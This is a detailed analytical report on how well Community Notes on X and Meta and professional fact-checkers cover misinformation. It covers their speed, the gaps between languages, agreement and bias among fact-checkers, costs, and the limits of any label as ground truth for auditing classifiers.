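In a count for Indicator, a publication about online deception, Mantzarlis found notes on 20.5% of the X posts that AFP's American bureau had fact-checked since April 2025, compared with 3.0% on Instagram. The Instagram posts without a note included false claims about a children's vaccine, the health benefits of nicotine pouches, and voter fraud in New York's mayoral election. Meta stood by its claim that it labels twice as many posts a day as before, and said its system is newer than X's and needs time.

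Both sides can be right, because volunteers and fact-checkers choose different posts. Suppose fact-checkers would label 100 posts a day and volunteers label 200, but only three posts are on both lists. The volunteers label twice as many posts but cover only 3% of those the fact-checkers would choose, while the fact-checkers would cover only 1.5% of those the volunteers label. Whether the public is better off depends on how many of the other 197 posts the volunteers label are false, how many people see them, and how much harm they do.

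It also isn't clear what Meta counted. In its announcement, Meta compared the number of notes with the number of fact-checks, but a spokesperson compared numbers of labelled posts. One fact-check could put labels on many copies of a post, as when Facebook's software matched the stroke claim to 1,400 links. If the announcement's wording is accurate, the comparison leaves those copies out.

Mantzarlis's later review of 6,519 notes displayed on Facebook, Instagram and Threads between October 4 and November 3, 2026 gives some idea of what volunteers choose to write about. A language model classified about a quarter of the notes (1,669) as concerning American politics. Mantzarlis checked 5% of the classifications by hand and agreed with 90% of that sample, so the count is approximate. Some of the notes debunked claims by politicians, whose false posts Meta used to forbid its fact-checkers from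 flagging.

### The count for the midterms

In October 2026 NewsGuard, which rates news sites, said that X's notes had "failed to flag 93.1% of false claims" about the midterms. The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026) repeats that wording and adds that 13 of the posts NewsGuard identified had notes. But IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's X 'Failed' to Flag 93% of False US Midterm Claims* (2026) describes the 93.1% as a share of sampled posts rather than of claims. If the 13 posts with notes made up the other 6.9%, NewsGuard must have examined about 188 posts.

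Those posts repeated 27 false claims, and IBTimes UK reports that posts spreading 23 of them went unflagged. The failure rate per claim is about 85%. The two rates differ because a claim that appears in 30 posts counts 30 times in the rate per post and once in the rate per claim, so a single rumour that raters can't agree on could produce dozens of misses.

EconoTimes' *X Accounted for 55% of Tracked Midterm False-Claim Appearances, NewsGuard Says* (2026) reports that a separate NewsGuard tracker found 382 appearances of the 27 claims on 12 platforms, 55% of them on X. That is about 210 appearances on X, but the 93.1% comes from a different sample.

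NewsGuard's list is also not a random sample of election misinformation, so 93.1% doesn't estimate X's overall miss rate. It is still a poor result for well-known falsehoods that had drawn millions of interactions. Musk's account had promoted at least four of the false claims, and none of those posts had a note.

*The trust consensus paradox*, from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a think tank, found similarly low coverage in a crisis. It examined widely shared false claims about Hurricanes Helene and Milton in 2024 and found visible notes on 10% of them.

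| Source of the count | Posts or claims examined | Share with a displayed note |
|---|---|---|
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 283 X posts about the 2024 election, all with a proposed note | 7% (accurate notes only) |
| ISD | Widely shared false claims about two hurricanes in 2024 | 10% |
| Mantzarlis | X posts that AFP's American bureau had fact-checked | 20.5% |
| Mantzarlis | Instagram posts that AFP's American bureau had fact-checked | 3.0% |
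| NewsGuard, in The Straits Times | About 188 X posts about the 2026 midterms | 6.9% |

These figures don't show whether X's coverage has improved or worsened, because the samples are too different. AFP's posts all had a published fact-check that a note writer could cite, which may help explain the higher figure for X. All of the counts also start with falsehoods that professionals had noticed, so they can't show how often volunteers catch something that professionals miss.

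### Delay

ISD found that the median misleading post on X had been up for more than 15 hours before a helpful note appeared, although most views and engagement come in the first few hours. In the hurricane sample, the average delay was 46 hours. According to VOX-Pol's *Crowd-Sourced Content Moderation*, the think tank Demos found that notes failed to curb the false information that fuelled the British riots of summer 2024, partly because users saw hardly any notes.

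Notes reduce the spread of a post once they appear. Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues (2026), in *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on X*, studied 237,180 chains of reposts from October 2022 to June 2024. EconoTimes reports that a displayed note reduced later spread by 61.2% on average, but that the researchers estimated notes reduced total engagement across the system by only 14.9%. The effect was weaker for political content and for posts from high-profile accounts.

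Delay could explain a gap of this size. If a post would normally get 10,000 reposts and a note appears after 7,500 of them, cutting the remaining 2,500 by 61.2% prevents 1,530 reposts, or about 15% of the total. If the same note appeared after 2,500 reposts, it would prevent 4,590, or about 46%. Showing notes sooner could therefore triple their effect without making them more persuasive.

Some notes also disappear after being displayed, which reduces coverage. In the data behind *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X*, 35,265 posts had a displayed note at some point, but only 25,437 had at least one that never lost its helpful status. On the other 28%, every displayed note later disappeared, at least temporarily. The number of posts with notes therefore depends on when researchers count them.

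### Who writes notes, and about what

About 40,000 people or AI accounts write at least one note on X in a typical month, according to Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues. About 605,000 write or rate notes. Since 2024, the top 1% of authors have written 36% of the displayed notes. Some of those authors are probably AI accounts.

Because so few writers are prolific, coverage depends partly on what interests them and what raters will approve. Poynter (2024) reports that raters had approved fewer than 6% of about 15,000 notes from just before the 2024 American election. In the sample of election posts it describes, those about celebrity endorsements had the most notes. Such claims are easy to check and don't divide people much. Another 41 notes concerned spam about X changing its "like" button to a ballot box. Hundreds of checkable claims in an X group devoted to election integrity had no notes, though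 some had millions of views.

Republicans' posts also receive more notes than Democrats', but differences in what the two sides post could explain much of the gap. Differences between languages are easier to see.

### Languages with few notes

*Community Notes: Crowd Participation and Dependence on Professional Fact-Checking Across Languages* (Stewart, Greenwold and Marselo, 2025) analyses all 671,358 notes that people wrote on X between September 2024 and June 2025. Software sorted the notes into 79 languages. English accounted for 62% of the notes, and the top five languages for 91%. The table shows seven of the larger languages. Its daily figures are calculated from the study's counts, and "fact-checkers" means organisations certified by the International Fact-Checking Network.

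| Language | Notes written | Share displayed | Displayed notes per day | Share citing fact-checkers | Share of those displayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 413,950 | 7.8% | 107 | 3.2% | 13.8% |
| Spanish | 62,753 | 9.2% | 19 | 3.3% | 10.8% |
| Japanese | 58,776 | 11.6% | 22 | 1.7% | 25.2% |
| Turkish | 14,621 | 16.5% | 8 | 2.1% | 26.0% |
| Polish | 5,523 | 5.8% | 1.1 | 2.6% | 5.6% |
| Italian | 3,224 | 8.0% | 0.8 | 11.2% | 6.9% |
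| Arabic | 2,269 | 7.3% | 0.5 | 1.4% | 18.8% |

X displayed only about one Arabic note every two days, mainly because few people wrote them. Only 896 people wrote any notes in Arabic. The share of Arabic notes that X displayed was almost as high as the share of English notes, so a better rating algorithm wouldn't do much to fix the shortage.

Of the 48 languages with fewer than 100 notes each, 42 had no displayed notes. X has models intended to help newer and non-English communities reach decisions, but they can't help much when hardly anyone writes or rates notes. People wrote fewer than 700 notes in seven Indian languages combined, although India is one of the countries that post most on X. But India had joined the programme only in April 2024, and some Indian users may write in English.

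The study can't show how much misinformation went unmarked in each language, because X doesn't release the posts along with the notes. A language with few notes may have few false posts. The counts for the smallest languages are the least reliable, since the software assigned every note to a language even when the match was uncertain. But the number of speakers doesn't explain the differences between languages well. Hebrew had more than twice as many notes as Arabic, and German nearly five times as many as Italian, although the two languages in each pair joined the programme at about the same time.

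Science Feedback's *Despite Community Notes, most content reviewed by fact-checkers in Europe goes unaddressed* measured coverage using a database of claims that more than 40 European fact-checking organisations had reviewed around the 2024 European Parliament election. X had taken no visible action on most of this content, and coverage varied between countries.

### How far notes rest on professional fact-checks

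Volunteers sometimes base their notes on the work of professional fact-checkers, whom they are supposed to replace. Borenstein and colleagues (2025), whose figures Stewart and colleagues cite, found that at least 5% of English notes link to a professional fact-checker, and 7% of displayed ones do. Stewart and colleagues found a lower share across all languages, 3.2%, perhaps partly because they counted only certified organisations.

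Raters approved 12.7% of the notes that cited a certified fact-checker and 8.1% of the others. The citation itself may not explain the difference, because fact-checkers tend to check claims for which they can find good evidence, and a contributor who looks up a fact-check may also write a better note. In Italian, raters approved notes that cited fact-checkers slightly less often than notes in general.

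At these approval rates, only about 5% of displayed notes cited a certified fact-checker. That share understates how much volunteers depend on professional fact-checkers. A writer may learn from a fact-check that a photo is old and then link to the original photo, or cite a newspaper that relied on the same fact-check. Those 5% of notes may also address many of the claims that are hardest to investigate without a journalist's time and contacts.

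Notes in languages other than English have less support from fact-checkers. Each of 24 languages has only one certified organisation that publishes mainly in it. Of the non-English notes that cited a fact-checker, 31% linked to at least one that publishes mainly in a language other than the note's. Meta has been one of the two largest sources of income for fact-checking organisations, and after Meta decided to end its partnership, 30% of those surveyed by the network expected to reduce their output. Withdrawing that money could weaken a source that Meta's own note writers use.

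### Contributors who leave

Notes need a steady supply of volunteers, and X has become worse at keeping them. Among authors active in the first half of 2023, 46% were still active a year later, compared with 31% of people who wrote their first note in the second half of 2024. New authors have also become less likely to write a second note within four months. X has so far replaced many of those who left, partly by opening the programme to new countries, but by late 2024 it had no countries left to add.

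One suspected cause is discouragement. The share of notes that X displays has been falling since May 2024, so most authors see most of their notes go unused. To test this, Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues compared new authors whose first note scored just above X's threshold for display with those whose first note scored just below it. Chance largely determines which side of the threshold such notes fall on, so the two groups should otherwise be similar.

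About 69% of contributors whose first note narrowly missed being displayed went on to write another. Having the first note displayed raised that share by an estimated 9.6 percentage points, but the plausible range was from a fall of 3.3 points to a rise of 23.5, which is consistent with a moderate effect or none. In May 2025, a fault briefly hid all notes on X, and contributions fell to 57% of their usual level. This suggests that visibility matters to some contributors, although many kept writing, perhaps because they hadn't noticed the fault.

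Competition from AI is another possible cause. Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues cite research by Zhou and Hou (2026), who found that engagement with Community Notes fell when X introduced Grok. People who can get an instant answer from a chatbot may see less reason to write a note or wait for one. AI note writers could also discourage human ones by getting to popular posts first. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* counted 27 enrolled AI accounts by March 2026, and a handful of AI accounts now supply most displayed notes. The total number of notes can therefore obscure the fact that human contributions remain far below their peak.

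Neither explanation accounts for the whole decline. One-year retention had already dropped from 46% to 40% by the end of 2024, before Grok began answering in public threads and well before X allowed AI to write notes.

### Trust in explanations

People who see a note tend to trust it more than a bare warning. In *Community notes increase trust in fact-checking on social media*, Drolsbach, Solovev and Pröllochs (2024) showed 1,810 Americans posts with either a community note or a short label calling the post misleading. Participants on both sides of politics found the notes more trustworthy than the labels. The explanation in the notes seemed to matter more than the fact that ordinary users had written them.

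If so, a platform could gain much of the same trust by showing a fact-checker's reasons instead of a one-word verdict. A language model can also write explanations. The experiment therefore supports explaining labels more strongly than it supports getting them from volunteers.

Notes also seem to change some people's minds. In Twitter's own survey, users who saw a helpful note were about 26% less likely to agree with the post it corrected. But people can trust a wrong explanation too, as happened with the false note about the Boston protest.

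### The Oversight Board's conditions

Meta's Oversight Board considered many of these weaknesses in an opinion published on March 26, 2026. It found that notes could improve online discussion and users' freedom of expression if they had enough scale and speed, and good safeguards against manipulation. It also warned that expanding them could contribute to real harm under repressive governments, around some elections, and during crises and conflicts. The Board's *Community Notes Policy Advisory Opinion* also warns that coordinated disinformation networks might abuse the system. Engadget's *Oversight Board tells Meta expanding Community Notes outside of US poses 'significant'* reports that the Board advised Meta to withhold notes from countries with conflict and high polarisation.

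These conditions are hard for a bridging system to meet. Agreement between camps is least likely in a deeply divided country, and ratings take time, which is short in a crisis. A small language community may not have enough raters even outside a crisis.

Fact-checkers took the opinion as support for their own work. EFCSN (2026), a European association of fact-checkers, and Full Fact's *Meta Oversight Board thinks Community Notes are inadequate as a standalone solution* both highlight the finding that notes alone can't deal with harmful misinformation. Both organisations have an interest in the outcome, but Tech Policy Press' *Oversight Board flags human rights risks in Meta's global Community Notes rollout* gives a similar account of the opinion. The Board did not recommend for or against expansion in general, because Meta had asked only which countries to leave out.

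Outsiders can't yet judge whether Meta's notes meet the conditions. According to Mantzarlis, the Board said Meta had promised to publish data "on par" with X's, which the Board took to include the text of notes, their ratings and users' requests. By November, Meta offered only a page linking to about 40 helpful notes from the previous 24 hours. Mantzarlis collected 6,519 notes because that page drew on a fuller data feed. The feed excludes notes that raters didn't approve, so nobody outside Meta can repeat the Center for Countering Digital Hate's test to find out how many accurate notes Meta's users never see.

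## What expert labels offer and what they cost

Volunteers can skip claims that are hard to check, whereas professionals have more time and training for them. But "expert" covers people who do different jobs. For example, Facebook users shared a rumour that pricking a stroke patient's finger could save their life. A professional fact-checker investigates whether the rumour is true by trying to find its source and calling neurologists. A neurologist, as a subject specialist, can answer the narrower question of whether drawing blood helps during a stroke. A moderator decides whether the post breaks a rule, such as a ban on health claims that could cause physical harm.

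A moderator may correctly leave up a false post that breaks no rule, or remove an accurate one that does, such as a true story that includes someone's home address. Removal records are therefore a poor guide to which posts are false.

Fact-checkers mostly come from journalism and work from documents, interviews and archived images. According to the International Fact-Checking Network's *State of the Fact-Checkers Report 2025* (2026), organisations that sign its code must disclose their funding, ownership, methods and corrections policy, and document each check well enough for others to repeat it. About 180 organisations have signed. The network and PolitiFact both belong to the Poynter Institute, an American nonprofit, so the network isn't independent of all the organisations it sets standards for.

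Subject specialists rely on research in their field and answer to their profession, but they may be no better than anyone else at tracing an edited video. Platform moderators train on a company's rulebook, often see little beyond the post, and answer to an employer that seldom publishes their reasoning. Community moderators, the volunteers who run a forum or group, know its members and rules but may have no training in checking claims.

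### How a fact-checker reaches a verdict

Ballotpedia's *The methodologies of fact-checking* compares how PolitiFact, FactCheck.org and The Washington Post's Fact Checker select topics, do research, evaluate claims and give verdicts. Even selecting topics requires judgement. According to *Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers* (Markowitz, Levine and colleagues, 2023), PolitiFact considers whether a statement contains a verifiable fact, leaves a misleading impression, is significant and is likely to be repeated. Snopes goes mainly by what its readers are interested in. FactCheck.org looks for claims of national significance and typically stops when a claim appears to be true.

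The fact-checker must then decide what the claim means. *"Fact-checking" fact checkers* (Lee, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) describes a dispute over a 2014 column by the Republican politician Ben Carson, who wrote that "anyone" involved in voter fraud should lose their citizenship and be deported. Snopes and PolitiFact both checked whether Carson had said this about illegal immigrants. Snopes took "anyone" to mean immigrants and rated the claim Mostly True, but PolitiFact thought the word could include any American and rated it Mostly False.

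Context can also change a verdict. Both organisations checked a rumour that members of Congress had given themselves a 21% pay rise, and found that salaries had not changed since 2009. Snopes rated the claim False, while PolitiFact chose Mostly False because lawmakers' office budgets had gone up. Timing matters too. In April 2021, Snopes rated as Unproven a claim that the rapper DMX had received a COVID-19 vaccine shortly before his heart attack. PolitiFact rated it False three days later.

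Finally, the fact-checker picks a rating from a scale, such as PolitiFact's six grades or the one to four "Pinocchios" that The Washington Post gave false statements. Poynter (2017) described assigning a rating as an editorial rather than a scientific method, and warned that editors' standards may shift gradually.

### How often fact-checkers agree

Comparing fact-checkers is hard because they seldom check the same claim. Altuncu, Başkent and colleagues (2025), in *FACTors*, collected 118,112 English-language fact-checks from 39 organisations. Their software found that more than one organisation had checked only 2,977 claims, about 2.6% of the total. It used a strict test for matching claims and probably missed some matches.

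In *Checking how fact-checkers check*, Lim (2018) compared PolitiFact with The Washington Post's Fact Checker, and Lee and colleagues compared PolitiFact with Snopes. Altuncu and colleagues also summarise a study of five Brazilian organisations. The result in the last row of the table, reported in *Fact-check?*, comes from a newer version of the study of Grok and Perplexity on X, in which researchers hired three fact-checkers to rate the same posts.

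| Fact-checkers | Items in common | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| PolitiFact and The Washington Post, 2013–2016 | 77 | 64% |
| PolitiFact and Snopes, 2016–2022 | 749 | 70% |
| Five Brazilian organisations, 2022 election | 142 | 68% |
| Three hired fact-checkers, posts on X | 188 | 59% |

These percentages include agreement by luck. If two fact-checkers each called 80% of claims false at random, they would agree 68% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement, corrects for this:

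kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

An early version of Lim's paper, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Checking how fact-checkers check?* (2017), reported a kappa of 0.52 and called this much lower than social scientists normally accept. Agreement on 49 of 77 statements would produce that score if 24% agreement were expected by chance.

Lee and colleagues are more optimistic. They read the 228 cases in which Snopes and PolitiFact gave different ratings and found only one real contradiction, the Carson claim. In 98 cases, Snopes used a finer scale, with labels such as Miscaptioned that PolitiFact lacks. Another 59 came from a difference in focus, as with congressional pay, and 13 from timing. In the remaining 57, the software had matched two claims that weren't quite the same.

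This is good evidence that the two organisations rarely dispute the underlying facts, but their labels still differ. A program trained on both verdicts about congressional pay would be given different labels for the same question. Even when Lee and colleagues merged True with Mostly True and False with Mostly False, the organisations differed on 193 of the 749 claims, or 26%. Leaving out the 57 mismatched claims raises agreement on the original ratings to about 75%. But the researchers checked only the disagreements by hand, so some of the agreements may also involve two different claims.

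Markowitz and colleagues took 513 statements that Donald Trump made as president and PolitiFact rated half true or worse, and looked for them in The Washington Post's list of 30,573 false or misleading statements. The Post had included 77.4% of them. The two outlets agreed moderately on how deceptive these statements were, and almost completely that they were false or misleading. The near-complete agreement is partly a result of the study's design. If the Post had checked one of the 513 statements and found it true, it would not have been on the list, and the researchers would have counted it as one the Post hadn't selected.

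Lim found that fact-checkers agreed fairly well on outright falsehoods but less well on statements in the ambiguous middle of the scale. One reason is that a single document can disprove an invented quotation, while rating a half-true claim requires deciding how much each part matters.

The scale itself also makes fact-checkers more likely to agree on claims at the bottom than on claims in the middle. Suppose each fact-checker independently picks the best grade 70% of the time, a grade one step too harsh 15% of the time and a grade one step too lenient 15% of the time. Two of them would give a claim in the middle of the scale the same grade about 54% of the time. For a claim that belongs at the very bottom, no harsher grade exists, so each picks the lowest grade 85% of the time and they match about 75% of the time, even though they are equally careful in both cases.

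Published fact-checks may also make agreement look easier than it is, because organisations can drop claims they can't resolve. *NewsBench* (2026), which tests the quality of news reporting by AI, had experts give a two-way verdict on claims they had not chosen. Their agreement was only 0.39 on Krippendorff's alpha, another measure that corrects for chance. One claim was that "most states" openly say the UN Security Council has a serious legitimacy problem, and reasonable experts could disagree about whether the evidence supports "most".

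Experts also overlook errors. The project's top-tier fact-checkers reviewed more than 200 claims that other experts had marked true and an AI judge had marked false. In 60% of these cases, the AI was right or the claim was ambiguous in a way that mattered. One such claim was that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile programme had expired, although some remained. The review covered only this kind of disagreement, so it doesn't measure the experts' overall error rate.

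### Choosing claims and judging them

A fact-checker can be biased in choosing which claims to check, in judging them, or in both. Suppose two parties each make 1,000 checkable claims, 200 of them false. A fact-checker who never gets a verdict wrong checks party A's 100 most suspicious claims and 100 random ones from party B. They might find 80 false claims from party A and about 20 from party B. Anyone who saw only the verdicts would conclude that party A makes false claims four times as often.

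*Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* cites research showing that PolitiFact rates Republicans' statements false about three times as often as Democrats', and says it is unclear whether such gaps come from biased selection or a real difference in misinformation. PolitiFact's ratings can't show which explanation is right, because they cover only the statements it chose to check.

A better test of how fact-checkers select claims starts with a list of rumours compiled without using fact-checks. Wack, Duskin and Hodel (2024), in *Political Fact-Checking Efforts are Constrained by Deficiencies in Coverage, Speed, and Reach*, used 135 false, misleading or unsupported rumours that academics had recorded on Twitter during the 2022 American midterms. They searched Google for fact-checks of each rumour and found them for 63 (47%).

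| Type of rumour | Number | Share with a fact-check |
|---|---|---|
| Promoted mainly by right-leaning users | 113 | 52% |
| Promoted mainly by left-leaning users | 19 | 21% |
| Improbable election results | 9 | 100% |
| Obstacles to voting | 32 | 19% |

Right-leaning rumours were about two and a half times as likely as left-leaning ones to get a fact-check. But when the researchers accounted for the type of claim and other characteristics, they found little evidence that partisanship affected coverage. Fact-checkers seem to have preferred claims that were easy to disprove, such as supposedly impossible vote totals, over one person's account of trouble at a polling place. If the right spreads more claims that are easy to disprove, its rumours will get more fact-checks even if nobody intends to single it out.

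A critic could reply that this preference is itself a bias, since it mostly burdens one side. The study is also too small to rule out a partisan effect. It included only 19 left-leaning rumours, so two more fact-checks would have raised their coverage from 21% to 32%. The study does show why an archive of fact-checks is a poor sample of misinformation. Right-leaning rumours outnumbered left-leaning ones by about six to one on the full list, but by about 15 to one among those with a fact-check.

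Selection also explains why fact-checkers rarely rate claims true. Lee and colleagues found that 11% of PolitiFact's articles and 29% of Snopes's rated a claim True or Mostly True. Using data from Altuncu and colleagues, *Fact-check?* calculates that 8% of verdicts across 39 organisations were "true", or 11% if "mostly true" is included. The share of "true" verdicts fell from 13% in 2015–2018 to 5% in 2022–2024. This need not mean that fact-checkers have become harsher, because they mostly investigate claims that already look doubtful. By contrast, Wisconsin Watch, which answers readers' questions with a yes or no, rated 74% of its claims true.

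Verdict bias is harder to measure. Altuncu and colleagues used a program to guess the political leaning of each organisation's articles. It placed more of them on the left than on the right, although a significant number leaned right. But the program assessed the articles' language, not whether their verdicts were correct. An article that debunks a conservative politician may sound left-leaning even if it is accurate.

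Markowitz and colleagues repeated part of their comparison for Joe Biden's first 100 days as president and found no sign of an ideological effect. PolitiFact and The Washington Post are therefore less likely to have disagreed for partisan reasons, but two outlets with the same leaning would also agree. In a stronger test, fact-checkers from both political sides would grade the same statements without knowing who made them.

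### Time, money and capacity

The International Fact-Checking Network surveyed 141 organisations about the year 2025. Its report gives their budgets but not the cost of a check. About three-quarters had less than $500,000 for the year, and 62% had ten or fewer full-time employees. An organisation that spent $300,000 and published 300 checks would have spent $1,000 per check, or less if some of the money went on other work, such as teaching media literacy. By comparison, a panel of 16 laypeople who each searched for evidence cost about $16 per article at 2020 rates.

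Fact-checks also arrive late. In the midterm study by Wack and colleagues, the median first fact-check appeared four days after the rumour did, by which time users had published 79% of the posts about it. For 32% of fact-checked rumours, the first fact-check took more than a week to appear. These delays include the time before anyone noticed the rumour, so they don't measure how long the investigation took.

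The Duke Reporters' Lab, a research centre that tracks fact-checkers, counted about 38,000 articles carrying a standard fact-check tag in the first five months of 2025, 6% fewer than in the same period of 2024. That is roughly 250 a day worldwide, close to the 300 a day implied by an older estimate. The collection used to study the midterms held 446 million election-related Twitter posts from less than three months. At 250 a day, fact-checkers would publish about 22,000 checks in that time, or one for every 20,000 of those posts. Most posts don't need a check, and one check can cover many copies, but the gap is still very large.

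Local politics gets especially little attention. The Duke Reporters' Lab's *Vast gaps in fact-checking across the U.S. allow politicians to elude scrutiny* found that local American outlets published 976 fact-checks between January 2022 and that year's election, covering more than 1,300 claims and leaving thousands unchecked. Most languages also have no fact-checker publishing in them. Ryan (2026), in *2026 census*, counts 437 active fact-checking projects working in 116 countries and 70 languages, out of roughly 7,000 languages worldwide.

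Capacity has shrunk since Meta ended its American programme. In 2025, 45% of the organisations in the network's survey lost revenue and 38% cut staff. Only 23% described their finances as sustainable. Of the 85 that answered a question about Meta's remaining programme, 38% got more than half their income from it. These organisations depend heavily on a company that may replace them with notes, and they might hesitate to criticise it.

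According to Ryan, ten fact-checking projects started in 2025 and more than 30 stopped. Logically Facts, based in Ireland, closed after losing its income from Meta and TikTok. The Washington Post ended its Fact Checker, which was one side of two of the comparisons described above, after its main writer, Glenn Kessler, left. The decline has been gradual so far. PolitiFact points out that the number of projects in mid-2026 was only 27 below the 2024 peak and still higher than in 2020.

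The surviving organisations have covered fewer subjects. Between 2024 and 2025, the share checking climate science claims fell from 75% to 56%, and the share checking health claims fell from 96% to 86%. The network couldn't tell whether shrinking budgets or deliberate choices caused this.

### Harm to moderators and fact-checkers

Human labelling can harm the people who do it. Shahid and colleagues review research on low-paid moderators in Africa, Asia and Latin America. Companies use these moderators' labour to build automated moderation systems. The research describes psychological trauma, recruiters who hide what the job involves, and companies that avoid responsibility for the harm. It doesn't establish how common the trauma is. Much of the risk comes from graphic violence and sexual abuse, so someone who only checks claims about taxes probably faces less of it. But general moderators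 can't choose to see only misinformation, and automation doesn't remove the exposure if the system needs human labels for training.

In the network's survey, 65% of fact-checking organisations reported harassment or threats in 2025, down from 78% a year earlier. About 20% faced legal action, and 29% reported government pressure or interference. Rosie Pioth, who founded Fact-Check Congo, had to leave the Republic of the Congo and her family after receiving threats over her reporting on a 1982 airport bombing. Threatened organisations may also avoid checking the claims that powerful people most want to protect.

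### The charge of political bias

Conservative advocates in the United States argue that fact-checking suppresses free speech and censors the right, but fact-checkers reject this, according to an AFP story carried by Energy Daily. PolitiFact reported that Angie Drobnic Holan, director of the International Fact-Checking Network, told a conference in June 2026 that "fact-checking is not censorship; it is not a partisan cause".

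The first half of that reply works better for an article on a fact-checker's own website than for a rating in Meta's programme. An article adds to the debate and leaves the original post alone, whereas a "false" rating also cuts the post's reach. Meta sets that penalty, but the fact-checker knows that the rating will trigger it. On partisanship, the evidence shows that fact-checkers have examined the American right more often, but not that they judge the same kind of claim more harshly when a conservative makes it.

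The survey on content juries by Martel and colleagues found that Republicans trust experts less than Democrats do. Behaviour on Twitter during the 2022 midterms suggests a wider gap. Wack and colleagues found that, among users who posted about the election rumours, 4.15% of left-leaning users shared a fact-check, compared with 0.30% of right-leaning users.

Right-leaning users also posted only 9% of the links to fact-checks of left-leaning rumours, while left-leaning users posted 85%. This fits a general distrust of fact-checkers better than a dislike of seeing their own side corrected. However, only four left-leaning rumours had a fact-check to share, and right-leaning users may not have come across them.

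Fact-checkers with conservative credentials might reach some of these readers, but there are now fewer of them. The Daily Caller stopped updating its Check Your Fact site in April 2025. The Dispatch promised to keep fact-checking without Meta's money, but by June 2026 its fact-check section had published only one piece since October 2025. Its editor, Steve Hayes, said that other articles had included fact-checks without the label and that he hoped to restart the section soon.

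## Can any label serve as ground truth?

Two professional fact-checkers who examine the same claim give it the same rating roughly 60% to 70% of the time. If they agreed more often, their labels would be more reliable (consistent between labellers) but not necessarily more valid (correct).

If two people label posts as true or false and disagree on 30% of them, one of them must be wrong about each disputed post, so their error rates average at least 15%. Their agreement on the other 70% doesn't show that those labels are correct, because they may both believe the same false rumour.

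### How biased labels distort an audit

Suppose a group writes 1,000 posts, 100 of them false. A labeller marks all 100 as false but also marks 90 accurate posts as false, perhaps because they are in a dialect the labeller doesn't know well. An auditor treats these labels as ground truth and tests two classifiers against them. One classifier is perfect, and the other gives the same answers as the labeller.

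| | Perfect classifier | Classifier that copies the labeller |
|---|---|---|
| Posts flagged | 100 | 190 |
| Misinformation caught, according to the labels | 100 of 190 (53%) | 190 of 190 (100%) |
| Misinformation actually caught | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| Accurate posts wrongly flagged, according to the labels | 0 of 810 | 0 of 810 |
| Accurate posts actually wrongly flagged | 0 of 900 | 90 of 900 (10%) |

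The perfect classifier seems to miss nearly half of the group's misinformation, because the auditor counts the 90 accurate posts it didn't flag as misses. The copy, which reproduces the auditor's labels, gets a perfect score even though it wrongly flags a tenth of the group's accurate posts.

The labeller's mistakes also distort comparisons between groups. Suppose a second group also writes 100 false posts out of 1,000, and the labeller judges all of its posts correctly. The perfect classifier appears to catch 100% of the second group's misinformation but only 53% of the first group's, so the auditor concludes that it is too lenient with the first group. A developer who lowers the first group's cut-off to close this gap will start flagging that group's accurate posts. The copy is unfair to the first group but passes the audit, because its measured error rates are the same for both groups.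 More labels from the same labeller would make these figures more precise but would not correct them.

Benchmarks can also be wrong on uncontroversial questions. Farahat (2026), in *Who Is the Regression About?*, checked how well a language model identified remote jobs in 35,618 LinkedIn postings. Judged against a field in the employers' own data, the model appeared to have wrongly flagged about 300 postings as remote. But the text of 86% of those postings described remote jobs, so the error was usually in the benchmark.

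### High test scores, different flags

Pessianzadeh, Jamie and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Detection*, used language models to look for misinformation in 133,813 Reddit posts from communities about breast, lung, colon and prostate cancer. Specialists had to label the test set, and because misinformation was rare in these communities, a random sample would have wasted their time. The researchers therefore used four models to screen posts, then sampled 200 that all four flagged as misinformation and 200 that none flagged.

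Two cancer specialists labelled the 400 posts, and a third settled their disagreements. The first two agreed well on whether a post contained misinformation, with a kappa of 0.85. The specialists found misinformation in only 161 posts, so at least 39 of the 200 posts that four models had unanimously flagged did not clearly contain any.

After testing 21 models, the researchers chose OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash. Each caught 98.1% of the misinformation in the test and correctly left about 83% of the other posts unflagged. On the full collection, GPT-4o flagged 2,933 posts and Gemini flagged 3,680. Both models flagged only 1,730 of the same posts, or 35% of the 4,883 that at least one of them flagged.

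The 98% figure can't have held for both models without a lot of false positives. If each model caught 98.1% of the misinformation in the collection, the two must have flagged at least 96.2% of it in common. They flagged only 1,730 of the same posts, so there could be at most about 1,800 posts with misinformation. In that case, at least 40% of GPT-4o's flags and 52% of Gemini's were wrong. If more of the flags were right, at least one model missed much more than 2% of the misinformation.

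The choice of test posts probably explains much of this. Four language models had already flagged nearly all the misinformation in the test, so it was the kind that such models easily detect. The test's accurate posts were unusually hard because they included dozens that all four had wrongly flagged. If the models had wrongly flagged 17% of accurate posts in the full collection, as they did in the test, each would have flagged more than 20,000. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models might agree more often, but a test built this way could mislead researchers about those too.

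Pessianzadeh and colleagues kept only the 1,730 posts on which the models agreed. They call these "high-confidence" misinformation, but warn that agreement between models is not clinical ground truth, because models can share biases and blind spots.

### Keeping the disagreement

The specialists agreed much less about how dangerous each piece of misinformation was, with a kappa of 0.30. Some of their disagreements about whether a post contained misinformation at all were over posts asking whether a home remedy works, which one reader may take as a question and another as a recommendation. The third specialist's decision gave each post a single label but hid the uncertainty, as the researchers acknowledge.

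A platform can keep every rating instead of only the majority label. If ten out of ten raters call one post false and six out of ten call another false, a majority vote gives both posts the same label. With the full ratings, the platform could reduce the reach of the first post and send the second to a specialist. A developer could also train a classifier to predict that 60% of raters would call the second post false, rather than penalising any prediction below 100%. The platform should also record who gave each rating. If raters disagree because a word means different things in their regions, the six who called the post false may have misread it.

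The spread of ratings still measures opinion. Adding a different kind of labeller helps if it makes different mistakes. Suppose a lay panel and a fact-checker each judge 80% of true-or-false claims correctly. If their errors are independent, they agree on 68% of claims, and about 94% of those shared judgements are correct. If they always make the same mistakes, they agree on every claim, but only 80% of their judgements are correct.

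Few misinformation labels are fully independent of one another. Laprevotte reviews research that found early community notes agreed with fact-checkers far more often than they disagreed. But volunteers sometimes base their notes on fact-checks, so an auditor who treated a note and a fact-check as separate findings would sometimes count one investigation twice.

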